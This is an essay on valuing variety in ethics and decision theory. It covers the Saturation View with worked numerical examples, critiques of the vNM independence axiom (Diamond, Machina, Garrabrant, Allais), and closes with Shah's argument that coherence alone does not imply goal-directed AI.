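In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai challenged people who value lives additively but also want to keep their taste for novelty. He asked how much a person would pay to see a typical film once or a hundred times, and how much to save one stranger or a hundred. Most people would not pay a hundred times as much in either case. We call this boredom when it concerns films and scope insensitivity when it concerns strangers. Yudkowsky had defended boredom as something to treasure but treated scope insensitivity as a mistake in arithmetic.

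Dai doubted that this insensitivity to numbers was a mere mistake, because the brain multiplies well enough in other settings and the insensitivity begins with numbers as low as two. He also noted that someone could decide to count saving two people as twice as valuable as saving one, even if it doesn't feel twice as good. Some people urge us to value lives this way, but nobody urges us to ignore our boredom and watch the film a hundred times. Dai concluded that any reason for valuing lives linearly, whatever we feel about them, should not apply equally well to films. One argument that fails this test is that we know strangers' lives are valuable because it feels good to save them. Watching a film also feels good, but we don't think it has any value beyond that feeling.

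Ex-Ante Pareto suggests a reason to sum value over people. Such a sum can count all the strangers equally and still give little weight to the last showing, because the hundredth stranger has as much to lose as the first, while a bored viewer gets much less from the hundredth showing than from the first. If each further stranger counted for less, the value of saving one would depend on how many others were already safe, and the Egyptology objection targets that kind of dependence.

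The case is harder if the viewer never gets bored and enjoys the hundredth showing as much as the first. Adding up enjoyment over time then favours watching the film again whenever nothing else is quite as enjoyable. Dai warned that people who edited away some of their boredoms might end up repeating the one thing that no longer bored them. He also warned that people who edited away all their scope insensitivity might sacrifice everything else they valued to help strangers who cared little about them. He bet that, after careful reflection, people would choose to become less easily bored and more empathetic, but would keep some boredom and stop short of valuing lives linearly.

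## The case that a world's value depends on its variety

Anyone who ranks worlds partly by their variety must deny that a world's value is the sum of the separate values of its lives. The philosopher G. E. Moore gave a classic defence of this kind of view in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts.

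### Wholes and their parts

Moore's example is seeing something beautiful, which he thought had great value. A beautiful object is worth little if nobody is aware of it. Awareness alone cannot supply the missing value, because being aware of something is often worth little too. Philosophers call a whole whose value differs from the sum of its parts' values an organic unity. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, finds the idea especially plausible in art, where an ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful.

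Some philosophers think a varied life is an organic unity too. Heathwood attributes to Roderick Chisholm and Noah Lemos the view that a life of suitably different days is better than a life that repeats one day, even if both lives have the same number of days and every day is equally good. Lemos (2010), in *Summation, Variety, and Indeterminate Value*, argued that this is a serious problem for theories that add up values. The idea is much older than Moore. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, quote Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that although an angel is better than a stone, it doesn't follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone.

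Moore also held that a part has the same value whether or not it belongs to a valuable whole. A reader of Forethought's summary of the Saturation View, who has an identical twin with a very similar life, asked whether that gives him less moral worth than other people. On Moore's account, his life is worth as much as anyone's, and only the value of the whole is less than the sum of the values of its parts. This distinction is partly verbal, though, because an agent deciding which life to add to a world considers how much each would improve the whole.

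The bonus for change in the A/B example makes AB an organic unity, worth 24 although its days contribute only 19. But Moore's principle doesn't determine which wholes are worth more than their parts, or by how much, so a theory of the value of variety has to supply a formula.

### The Saturation View

On William MacAskill and Christian Tarsney's Saturation View, a world's value depends on its variety. Each value-bearer, whether a life or a single experience, has a level of welfare and a *type*, which covers all its other qualities. The type of an experience might include whether it is joyful or awe-inspiring, whether it is visual or tactile, what it is about and how complex it is. The possible types form a landscape in which similar types lie close together.

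MacAskill compares the landscape to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lights. Each experience sends current to the light above its hue and to the lights nearby. More current makes a spot brighter, but each addition makes less difference than the last, and the brightness can never exceed a certain limit.

The appendix to Forethought's draft turns this picture into a formula. In its simplest version, the positive *intensity* at a point s in the landscape is

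I⁺(s) = Σ uᵢ · σ(tᵢ, s),

where the sum runs over the value-bearers with positive welfare, uᵢ is the welfare of value-bearer i, and tᵢ is its type. The factor σ is 1 at the value-bearer's own type and falls to 0 beyond a certain distance. Negative intensity, I⁻(s), adds up the suffering near s in the same way. A *saturation function* φ then converts intensity into brightness. It rises from 0 towards 1 and is concave, so it flattens out as intensity grows. The value of a world w is

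V(w) = ∫ C(s) · [φ(I⁺(s)) − φ(I⁻(s))] dμ(s),

where C(s) is the most value available at s and μ measures the size of each region. So V is still a sum (or an integral, if the types form a continuum), but it runs over the landscape of types and not over lives. The total of C is finite, which puts a limit on how good or bad a world can be.

On the Saturation View, an exact copy of a mind adds almost as much value as the original at first, and so does a copy that sees a background object in a slightly different shade. Both add less as their shared region fills up. MacAskill contrasts this with Scott Alexander's short story "Answer to Job", in which two minds in identical bliss count as one person. Under that rule, the exact copy adds nothing, but the slightly altered one counts in full. A civilization could then keep adding value by varying trivial details, which is the kind of error Carlsmith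 worried about.

### A landscape of nine types

Forethought's draft illustrates the view with nine types on a three-by-three grid. The central type is for experiences with a welfare between −0.01 and 0.01, and the eight outer types are for all the others. An experience of an outer type spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. That makes four cells for a corner type and six for a type in the middle of an edge. An experience of the central type affects only its own cell. The saturation function is

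φ(x) = x/(x + 1),

so an intensity of 1 gives a brightness of 0.5, and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75. The value of a world is its total positive brightness minus its total negative brightness.

The draft's sample world contains two red experiences with welfares of 3 and 5, a purple one at 6 and a turquoise one at −4. Suppose red is the top left corner and purple is next to it, in the middle of the top edge. The red experiences have a total welfare of 8, so they add 2 to each of four cells. The purple one adds 1 to each of six, including all four of red's. The positive intensities are then:

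| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Centre | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive brightness is 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. Turquoise is another corner type, so its suffering puts a negative intensity of 1 in four cells. The negative brightness is therefore 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the world's value is 4 − 2 = 2.

Now compare two worlds with a total welfare of 6,000 each. In one, all the experiences belong to a single edge type. Six cells have an intensity of 1,000, and the value is 6 × 1000/1001 ≈ 5.99. In the other, the eight outer types have equal shares of the welfare. Each corner cell then has an intensity of 437.5, each edge cell 750 and the centre 1,250, so the value is

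4 × 437.5/438.5 + 4 × 750/751 + 1250/1251 ≈ 8.98.

The value of a world with only one type of experience can never reach 6, while the value of a varied world can come as close to 9 as we like. Eight experiences with a welfare of 3, one of each outer type, have a value of 6.38, so a world containing just these is better than any number of copies of a single experience, however good.

Variety makes much less difference when there is little welfare to distribute:

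| Total welfare | One edge type | Equal shares for eight types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 6,000 | 5.99 | 8.98 |

At low intensities φ is nearly a straight line, so the value of a world is nearly proportional to its total welfare. MacAskill suggests functions that stay nearly straight over a wider range, such as x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k). With k = 10, an intensity of 0.5 gives a brightness of 0.49995, whereas x/(x + 1) gives 0.33. He thinks the total view, like Newtonian mechanics, may be approximately right in ordinary situations and fail only in unusual ones.

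The limit on brightness reverses the result about the civilization with 60 units of resources. That civilization could produce total welfare of 300 by making only contented lives, or 270 by spending half its resources on adventurous ones. If each kind of life lights one cell of its own, the contented lives alone are worth 300/301 ≈ 0.997, while the mixture is worth 150/151 + 120/121 ≈ 1.985.

A world's value depends on how much of the landscape its types cover, not on how many types there are. On the nine-cell grid, the types in the middle of two opposite edges together reach every cell. If they share the 6,000 equally, the world is worth 8.99, slightly more than a world with all eight types. A future of just two endlessly repeated experiences is hardly what people who value variety have in mind. MacAskill avoids this result in the full theory by assuming that each type reaches only a tiny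 part of the landscape, so coming close to the maximum would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience.

### Coherent but not separable

An agent that ranks lotteries by the expected value of V satisfies the vNM axioms, whatever numbers V assigns to worlds. MacAskill wants to keep the axioms. In a footnote to Forethought's draft, he says he finds the alternatives, such as ignoring small probabilities, very unsatisfying.

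Such an agent values variety within a world but not between possible worlds. A world with 6,000 units of welfare in the type at the top edge is worth 5.99, as is a world with 6,000 in the type at the bottom edge, so a coin toss between them is also worth 5.99. A world that contains 3,000 of each is worth 8.99. The same pattern appears in the A/B example, where the agent wants both A and B in its history but gains nothing from tossing a coin between them.

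The limit on value also affects which risks the agent takes. A single purple experience at 6 is worth 3. No world on the grid is worth as much as 9, so the agent would not trade this experience for a gamble with a one-in-three chance of any other world and an empty world otherwise. An agent that simply added up welfare would accept a one-in-a-million chance if the prize were large enough.

In Harsanyi's terms, the Saturation View keeps the axioms for the moral ranking and gives up Ex-Ante Pareto. A restricted version still holds, because φ always increases with intensity. If two worlds contain the same value-bearers with the same types, and some have more welfare in the first world and none have less, the first is better. In *Valuing Diversity*, Livermore (2024) similarly restricts Pareto for his own theory by holding the diversity of experiences constant.

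The view also gives up separability between value-bearers. Suppose we can add either a red experience with welfare 8 or an experience of the type in the opposite corner with welfare 4. In an empty world, the red experience is better, since it adds 4 × 2/3 ≈ 2.67 and the other adds 4 × 0.5 = 2. But if the world already contains red experiences with a total welfare of 400, the red experience adds less than 0.001, while the one in the opposite corner still adds 1.5.

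This kind of dependence has limits. MacAskill calls the set of cells that a population lights at all its *footprint*. If populations P and Q have footprints with no cell in common, then

V(P and Q together) = V(P) + V(Q).

MacAskill calls this disjoint-footprint additivity. It holds because each cell gets all its intensity from one of the populations, so the presence of the other doesn't change that cell's intensity. Adding Q to each of two populations therefore cannot change which of them is better, as long as Q's footprint overlaps with neither.

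We need a larger grid to see it, because every outer type on the small one also lights the centre. On a large grid, a type away from the border lights nine cells, so an experience of that type with a welfare of 9 gives each cell an intensity of 1, for a total value of 4.5. Two such experiences are worth 9 together if their types are three columns apart, but only 9 × 2/3 = 6 if they are of the same type.

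The A/B agent's preferences have a similar local structure, but they involve interactions between neighbouring days, whereas the Saturation View involves interactions between similar types, wherever and whenever they occur. Under that view, a world where all the painters live before all the sailors is exactly as good as one where they alternate.

### Experiences or lives

Livermore's theory, which he calls heteric welfarism, counts the diversity of experience as a separate consideration alongside well-being and its fair distribution. To motivate it, he imagines a plan to settle other solar systems. Each ship carries frozen embryos for a colony that will support about a million people. Using the same set of embryos for every ship is easier, so the planners could found more colonies if the colonies were nearly identical. Livermore stipulates that these colonies would have more total well-being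 than fewer, unique ones, even after allowing for the risk that one problem might destroy them all, and that the colonists don't mind having near-copies elsewhere. He still sees some reason to prefer the unique colonies.

The people in each colony differ from one another and can have real friendships, so this case avoids the objection that copying one person would ruin everyone's relationships. It also tests the suggestion that a maximizer could copy whole communities. Readers who were not troubled by a universe of improved Earths may also see nothing wrong with the identical colonies.

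Livermore proposes measuring diversity with an index devised by the economist Martin Weitzman. We add items one at a time, always choosing the one closest to those we already have, and total the distances. Two species of ant count as less diverse than an ant and a primate, and an exact copy of an item doesn't increase the total.

The result depends on whether the items are experiences or lives. Livermore imagines three people who have three experiences each, all equally good:

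| | Abe | Betty | Caleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left World | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Y | X, Z, Z |
| Right World | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |

Both worlds contain X, Y and Z three times each, so their experiences are equally diverse. But everyone in Right World lives the same life, so its diversity of lives is zero. Livermore prefers to count lives, because he doubts that we can divide a life into separate experiences. MacAskill leans towards counting experiences. He argues that if lives were the units, the Saturation View would imply that we should help people with unusual lives before people with ordinary ones, even when those with ordinary lives are worse off and would benefit more.

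Counting experiences weakens the case against Homogeneity. On the nine-cell grid, if the total welfare from each type of experience is the same in both worlds, a world of identical people who each have all eight outer types is worth exactly as much as a world of specialists who each have one. A reader of Forethought's summary asked how bad it would be to copy a life that already included friendship, romance, sport, scholarship and art. If the landscape is as large as MacAskill supposes, one life could cover only a little of it, however many times it was copied. The problem would then be that so many kinds of experience are missing, and it would not matter in itself that everyone lives the same life.

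This view also affects Parfit's repugnant conclusion. On the grid, experiences that are barely worth having can light only the central cell, so any number of them is worth less than 1 in total, while a single red experience at 4 is worth 2. But a life can also be barely worth living because its great joys and great miseries nearly cancel out. If we count experiences, enough lives of this kind could be better than any given number of wonderful ones. MacAskill accepts this and doesn't find it repugnant.

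### Is variety good in itself?

People have many reasons to want variety even if it isn't valuable in itself. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes an argument by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that societies achieve more when their members care intensely about different things, and that a few of the unusual moral views people try prove to be real advances. Heathwood notes that critics such as Fred Feldman similarly explain the appeal of varied lives by the boredom that repetition causes.

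MacAskill tries to set such reasons aside by stipulating that endlessly repeating one's best experience would never become boring. He still expects most people to prefer a life full of different wonderful experiences. He then appeals to the idea, from the philosophers C. I. Lewis and Richard Hare, that we should judge a world by imagining that we will live through every life in it. On this view, someone who would not want to live one life a trillion times has a reason to prefer Variety to Homogeneity.

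A commenter on Forethought's replies pointed out that repeating an experience exactly would mean forgetting it each time. Someone who had forgotten a film would enjoy the twentieth viewing as much as the first, so the commenter would choose the better experience every time. This objection seems strong against the imagined observer, who would live through each copy without remembering the earlier ones. MacAskill could answer that we may care about the shape of a whole life without being able to remember it. But another commenter doubted that this carries over to worlds, because we judge lives as wholes much more than we do worlds.

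MacAskill offers a more speculative link between lives and worlds. Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity with a future person, with the right kind of cause. If we drop the requirement about the cause, a person with a very similar mind in a distant galaxy may be, to some degree, a continuation of me. Variety among similar lives would then resemble variety within one life.

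Another argument is that doing or making something has more value the first time. Michelangelo's *David* seems to have been worth more than any of its replicas, and the first journey to the South Pole seems to have been a greater achievement than the thousandth. MacAskill suggests that the same may be true of lives and experiences. People who think only welfare matters could accept a version of this argument, in which the *David* had special value because it made a new type of experience possible.

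The examples fit the Saturation View imperfectly. Being first depends on order, which doesn't affect V, and the copies in Homogeneity might all begin at the same moment. The *David* may be special because Michelangelo carved it, however many similar statues exist. Baum and Owe discuss Napoleon's hat, an otherwise ordinary hat that people value for its connection with Napoleon.

MacAskill also relies on a more direct intuition. He imagines a moment of love or insight far better than anything humans have yet experienced. It never happens because another moment is slightly better and uses the same resources. A world that repeats the other moment almost endlessly seems to him to have lost something. The same commenter replied that this sense of loss might come from the usefulness of novelty. MacAskill admits in Forethought's replies that his view probably won't move people who don't share the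 intuition.

Baum and Owe conclude that many kinds of diversity have intrinsic value, but that this value may be weak compared with others. They discuss the objection that a prison could improve its gender balance by locking up more women, which nobody considers a good reason to do so. They reply that diversity can have value and still be outweighed in this case. A weak preference for variety might favor Variety over a slightly happier Homogeneity, but it would not support the Saturation View's claim that a few different experiences can be better than any number of copies of a single better experience.

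Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* defends variety as a means rather than an end. Following John Stuart Mill, it argues that people find out which lives are worth living by trying them, and that no theorist could know this in advance. It also objects that the map of types reproduces its makers' intuitions. MacAskill largely concedes this, since he chose the structure partly to get results he finds plausible. The Saturation View is therefore better evidence that a preference for variety can be consistent than that it is correct.

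### Cheap suffering

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view concerns suffering. If the badness of suffering levels off as the value of happiness does on his view, adding more suffering to a world that already contains a lot hardly makes it worse.

On the nine-cell grid, suppose a world contains 4,000 units of suffering of one corner type and nothing else. Its value is −4 × 1000/1001 ≈ −3.996. Another 4,000 units lower this to −4 × 2000/2001 ≈ −3.998, a loss of only 0.002, although the first 4 units lowered the value by 2. Adding one barely pleasant experience with a welfare of 0.005 raises the value by about 0.005, so the two additions together make the world better, even though the new victims suffer just as much as the earlier ones did. A reader of Forethought's summary argued that, with enough bliss and torment of the same kinds elsewhere, it could even be good to move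 people from bliss to torment so that one person could taste the first M&M.

MacAskill replies that any view with a limit on how bad things can get has a similar problem when combined with expected value. If another trillion suffering lives always made a world worse by at least some fixed amount, adding trillion after trillion would eventually pass the limit. So at some point, a trillion more must lower the world's value by less than one barely good life would add to an empty universe. On such a view, an agent who thinks the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain that much suffering should accept an offer that creates one barely good life if it is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. MacAskill would make such cases rarer by setting the limit extremely low and keeping φ nearly linear until there are astronomical numbers of near-copies, but he acknowledges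 that the problem remains in principle.

Treating suffering like happiness also implies that varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering. A world with one type of torment can be no worse than −6 on the grid, while a world with many types can approach −9. MacAskill weakly shares this intuition, but notes that his view could instead treat all suffering as a single type, so that variety would not make it worse. Even then, if that one type could saturate, additional suffering would eventually make the world only slightly worse.

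Livermore thinks suffering should count the same whether it is common or rare. He sees no reason why an agent that values diverse happiness must also care how diverse suffering is. A version of the Saturation View that fits his position would limit the value of happiness but add up suffering without limit. An agent that accepted it would still be coherent, and its best worlds would still be varied. But on the nine-cell grid, a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million units of suffering would outweigh the best possible world. MacAskill rejects this version because the agent would devote itself to preventing tiny chances of enormous suffering, however much happiness it had to give up.

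## The case for rejecting the independence axiom

The A/B agent and the Saturation View keep the vNM axioms, but some critics think the axioms themselves make agents too uniform. They think tossing a coin between two equally good options is sometimes better than choosing either one, and they reject independence because it rules this out.

### Diamond's coin

The economist Peter Diamond raised an objection of this kind to Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism in 1967. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, from *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, an impartial person has one indivisible good. Robbie and Bobbie would benefit from it equally and deserve it equally. The person can give it to either of them or toss a fair coin to decide.

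| Option | Heads | Tails | Robbie's chance | Bobbie's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Robbie | Robbie gets it | Robbie gets it | 1 | 0 |
| Give it to Bobbie | Bobbie gets it | Bobbie gets it | 0 | 1 |
| Toss the coin | Bobbie gets it | Robbie gets it | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Giving the good to Robbie is exactly as good as giving it to Bobbie, so independence implies that tossing a coin between them is exactly as good as giving it to Robbie outright. Harsanyi's sum is also the same for both options. If having the good is worth 1 to each of them, the total is 1 + 0 when Robbie gets it outright and 1/2 + 1/2 with the toss. But many people think the toss is better because it gives both of them a chance.

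Bradley and Stefánsson explain this preference by suggesting that chances have diminishing value, so that a 50% chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. For instance, if a chance of p were worth √p, the toss would be worth 0.71 to each person, or 1.41 in total, compared with 1 for giving the good to either of them.

Diamond's example doesn't conflict with Ex-Ante Pareto. Robbie would rather have the good outright and Bobbie would rather have the toss, so the principle doesn't rank the two options. Someone persuaded by Diamond can therefore keep Ex-Ante Pareto and give up independence for the moral ranking, whereas the Saturation View keeps independence and gives up Ex-Ante Pareto.

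### The mother who doesn't toss again

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, discussed a mother who has an item that only one of her two children can have. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose. Suppose the older child wins the toss. The younger one might point out that their mother preferred a toss to giving the item to the older child, which is what she is about to do, and ask her to toss again. If she accepted this argument, she would have to accept it after every toss, and neither child would ever get the item.

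The mother in Machina's example doesn't toss the coin again. She thinks the younger child has had a fair chance, and this still matters to her after the coin has landed. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's answer to critics who think people like her can be exploited. The critics assume that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, which is a form of the separability she rejects.

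Bradley and Stefánsson add that a second toss would make the procedure unfair. If she tossed again only when the first toss favoured the older child, that child would have to win twice, giving them a 1/4 chance and the younger child a 3/4 chance. They also mention the explanation that the older child owns the item once the coin has landed, so the younger child no longer has a claim to it.

The mother has nothing to gain by changing her mind, but Bradley and Stefánsson describe a case in which the person choosing does. That person can give the whole of a good to one person, or toss a coin to decide which of two others gets slightly less of it, say 0.99. Either result of the toss is slightly worse than giving the first person all of it, but a chooser who wants to spread the chances may still prefer the toss. Once the coin has landed, the chooser could bring about a better outcome by ignoring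 the result and giving the first person the whole good.

Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the chances were a benefit in themselves, and that ignoring the result of the toss would take that benefit away. Their reply depends on the chance still being worth something to the person who has just lost, which a critic could deny.

### Geometric rationality

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a more general reason for mixing. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, uses this name for a group of methods that tend to maximize a geometric average. To find the geometric average of x₁, …, xₙ with weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1, we multiply powers of the numbers instead of adding them:

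G = x₁^w₁ · x₂^w₂ · … · xₙ^wₙ.

The geometric average of two equally weighted numbers is the square root of their product. If any number with a positive weight is 0, the average is 0, so an agent that maximizes it avoids options that make any of those numbers 0.

One of these methods, Kelly betting, is a rule for how much to stake. Suppose a gambler has $100 and can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Betting everything on heads gives the highest ordinary average, 0.6 × $200 = $120, but its geometric average is 0 because the gambler might lose everything. Betting $20 gives the highest geometric average, 120^0.6 × 80^0.4 ≈ $102. This caution doesn't violate independence, because maximizing the geometric average of wealth is the same as maximizing its expected logarithm. The gambler is therefore an expected-utility maximizer with a logarithmic utility function.

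Independence fails when an agent has several utility functions, perhaps for different people or different sides of one person, and evaluates each lottery by the geometric average of their expected values. Suppose someone with a free day has two sides with equal weight, one that likes painting and one that likes sailing. The first assigns a utility of 10 to a day of painting and 0 to a day of sailing. The second assigns 9 to sailing and 0 to painting.

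| Plan | Painting side | Sailing side | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sail | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 5 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 4.74 |

She paints if she maximizes the ordinary average but tosses the coin if she maximizes the geometric average, even though she will spend the day either only painting or only sailing. Selden's wine and milk example had the same structure, because that agent also averaged over the possible results for each drink before multiplying.

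In general, if the painting side has weight w and she paints with probability p, the geometric average is

(10p)^w · (9(1 − p))^(1 − w),

which is highest when p = w. A side with 70% of the weight therefore gets a 70% chance of having its way. The 10 and the 9 make no difference to the best value of p, because each only multiplies the result by a constant. This avoids one problem for Harsanyi's sum, which requires us to compare the sizes of different people's utilities.

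However, the geometric average requires a zero point, which vNM utility functions lack. If we add 100 to every score in the example, painting gives √(110 × 100) ≈ 104.9 and the coin gives √(105 × 104.5) ≈ 104.7. She then paints without tossing the coin, although neither side has changed its preferences between lotteries. Anyone who uses the rule must therefore explain what a score of 0 means.

Garrabrant illustrates the conflict with independence with a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like much more than either city. Suppose their utilities are:

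| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

If California is not an option, the couple chooses Boston, with a geometric average of √(2 × 4) ≈ 2.83, over Atlanta, with √(4 × 1) = 2. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob gets the job and they move to California. If they plan on Atlanta otherwise, Alice's expected utility is 2.4 and Bob's is 8.2, for a geometric average of 4.44. If they plan on Boston, the figures are 2 and 8.8, for a geometric average of 4.20. They now choose Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already does so well from the chance of California. This reversal violates independence, since the 80% chance of California is the same in both plans.

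If the job falls through, Garrabrant's couple still moves to Atlanta. Like Machina's mother, they think the chance of an outcome affects what is fair even if that outcome doesn't happen. Garrabrant assumes that Bob has no efficient way to compensate Alice for living in Boston. If Bob had one, both might be better off agreeing that he would compensate her. Garrabrant also thinks one person might reasonably treat different kinds of preferences the way the couple treats its two members.

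### Independence without coins

*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a broader case against the axiom, comparing it to Euclid's postulate about parallel lines. Mathematicians tried for centuries to derive that postulate from the others, until they found that consistent geometries could do without it. The essay argues that decision theory can similarly do without independence, and that an agent that violates the axiom can still avoid exploitation if it sticks to its plans.

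One of its main examples is a pair of choices known as the Allais paradox:

| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First | €1 million for certain | 89% chance of €1 million, 10% chance of €5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | 11% chance of €1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of €5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. In each choice, both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is €1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under independence, this shared part should make no difference, so anyone who prefers the safer option in the first choice should also prefer it in the second. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that the shared part does matter, because in the first choice it makes the safer option a sure €1 million and gives people something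 to lose.

Someone who makes the Allais choices need not want to toss coins. *On The Independence Axiom* lists betweenness theories among the alternatives to expected utility. These theories drop independence but still hold that any mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either. Machina's mother violates these theories too. The Allais choices may therefore be a reason to reject independence without being a reason to prefer mixtures.

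The essay also relies on ergodicity economics, a programme associated with Ole Peters, in which agents maximize the long-run growth of their wealth. When gains and losses compound, this leads to the same logarithmic rule as Kelly betting. Within one kind of gamble, such an agent maximizes expected utility in the ordinary way, but according to the essay it violates independence because it uses a different utility function when the kind of gamble changes.

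### Putting the fair draw into the outcome

Defenders of independence usually answer Diamond by describing the outcomes more fully, as in the case of the mother with the old car. Suppose she gives "she gets it after a fair toss" a utility of 10.1 and "she gets it because her mother chose her" a utility of 10, and does the same for her other child. The toss then has an expected utility of 10.1, while choosing either child gives 10, so the mother prefers the toss and still satisfies all four axioms.

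This also explains why she doesn't toss again. After the first toss, she can give the winner the thing as the result of a fair draw, an outcome with a utility of 10.1. If she tosses again, whoever wins does so only because she refused to accept the first result, and she has no reason to assign that outcome a utility above 10. The first toss is still no better than its best prize, since each prize is worth 10.1, but she cannot get either prize by simply choosing a child.

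The same reply works for Alice and Bob if "Atlanta after losing a good chance of California" can have higher utility for the couple than Atlanta alone. Stefánsson (2015) developed a decision theory in which the value of what actually happens can depend on what could have happened. Bradley and Stefánsson don't take a side on whether we should include chances in outcomes or give up the principle that options with equally good outcomes in every case are equally good.

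The reply fails if outcomes contain only the final payoffs. Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, describe someone who likes getting $8 while another person gets $5 at least as much as $7 each. They then add a coin flip in which heads gives the first person $1,000 and the other nothing, and tails gives them one of the two smaller divisions. The first person now prefers $7 each on tails, because the heads result is so unfair. No utility function that depends only on the two amounts can represent these preferences. Fudenberg and Levine show that five leading economic models of fairness fail to capture the concern for fair chances if we use them as utility functions for lotteries.

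*On The Independence Axiom* objects that describing outcomes more fully makes the axiom impossible to violate, because we can always add whatever caused an apparent violation to the description. It criticizes the axiom as applied to tangible things such as money, goods and years of life. A defender of the fuller descriptions can answer that the mother cares about fairness, so leaving it out misdescribes her choice. How much can be added to outcomes in general is a separate question, but her case only requires a record of how she decided.

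The essay *VNM expected utility theory* offers a different defence, in which indifference in the vNM sense allows for weak preferences. The mother might prefer the toss but be unwilling to give up any chance of something more important to get it. *On The Independence Axiom* accepts that this may work for small violations but not for large ones. The defence also seems not to fit the person who gives up a hundredth of the good to toss a coin, since that person's preference is strong enough to make a sacrifice for.

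### Variety between chances and variety within a world

De Giorgi and Mahmoud (2016), in *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice*, distinguish two meanings of mixing investments, holding some of each and choosing one at random. Suppose one investment pays $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and another pays $100 on tails and nothing on heads. An investor can buy half of each and get $50 for certain, or use a second coin to decide which one to buy. If utility is the square root of the payoff, each investment has an expected utility of 5. Buying half of each raises this to √50 ≈ 7.07, but letting the second coin decide leaves it at 5. Under expected utility theory, De Giorgi and Mahmoud explain, a preference for holding a mixture comes from a concave utility function and does not require any liking for extra randomness.

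Preferences about fairness between people divide in a similar way. Fudenberg and Levine compare a coin toss that gives two people either $1 each or nothing each with one that gives $1 to one of them and nothing to the other. Both tosses give each person an even chance of $1, but many people may prefer the first because the two always end up equal. A utility function over pairs of payoffs can express this preference without violating independence. A rule based only on each person's expected utility cannot express it, even if the rule favours fair chances.

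Geometric averaging has the same problem with variety in a world. The toss that made Ann and Bob a painter and a sailor, in either order, was no better for either of them than the toss that gave them the same life, so the geometric average is the same for both tosses. Someone who wants the world to contain both a painter and a sailor needs a utility function that depends on both lives together.

An agent can in fact like mixing by chance and dislike variety within a world. Suppose an agent has two equally weighted utility functions over three-day histories. One gives AAA a utility of 9 and every other history a utility of 1. The other does the same for BBB. The agent ranks lotteries by the geometric average of the two expected utilities. Compare it with the A/B agent:

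| Option | Geometric agent | A/B agent |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | √(9 × 1) = 3 | 30 |
| BBB | √(1 × 9) = 3 | 27 |
| ABA | √(1 × 1) = 1 | 39 |
| Coin toss between AAA and BBB | √(5 × 5) = 5 | 28.5 |

The geometric agent prefers a coin toss between AAA and BBB to either history alone, so it violates independence, but it ranks every varied history below both. If it could choose any lottery over the eight histories, it would choose this toss, and its world would be uniform whichever way the coin landed. The A/B agent likes a varied history best and would never choose a toss over it.

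## How much may be counted as part of an outcome

The A/B agent can prefer ABA to AAA because its outcomes are whole histories. But if an outcome can include anything, every behaviour maximizes some utility function. Coherence would then be a weak recommendation for a taste for variety.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in 2018 against the claim that the vNM theorem shows that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. His construction starts with a policy, which is a rule that fixes what an agent does after every possible history. For a whole history h, let

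U(h) = 1 if the agent does what the policy prescribes at every step of h, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets a utility of 1 however chance events turn out, and no history is worth more, so the agent maximizes expected utility whatever the policy is. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground. With this utility function, the creature wants exactly the twitches it makes.

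The utility of 1 has to be assigned to the history as a whole, rather than to each step that matches the policy. Suppose the policy is to leave a ten-day game on the first day, but to press a button every day if the agent is still playing. If each matching step gave the agent 1, leaving at once would give it a total of 1. Staying on the first day and pressing the button on the other nine would give it 9, so an agent maximizing its total would break the policy.

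Shah concluded that coherence alone cannot show that a system will pursue goals, because the twitching creature is coherent and has no goal in the ordinary sense. The same construction applies to uniformity and variety, so a policy that chooses A every day and one that alternates between A and B each maximize their own U.

A utility function U over histories can even represent preferences that appear to violate independence. If the history records how the agent chose, U can assign 1 to ABA after a coin toss and 0 to ABA without one.

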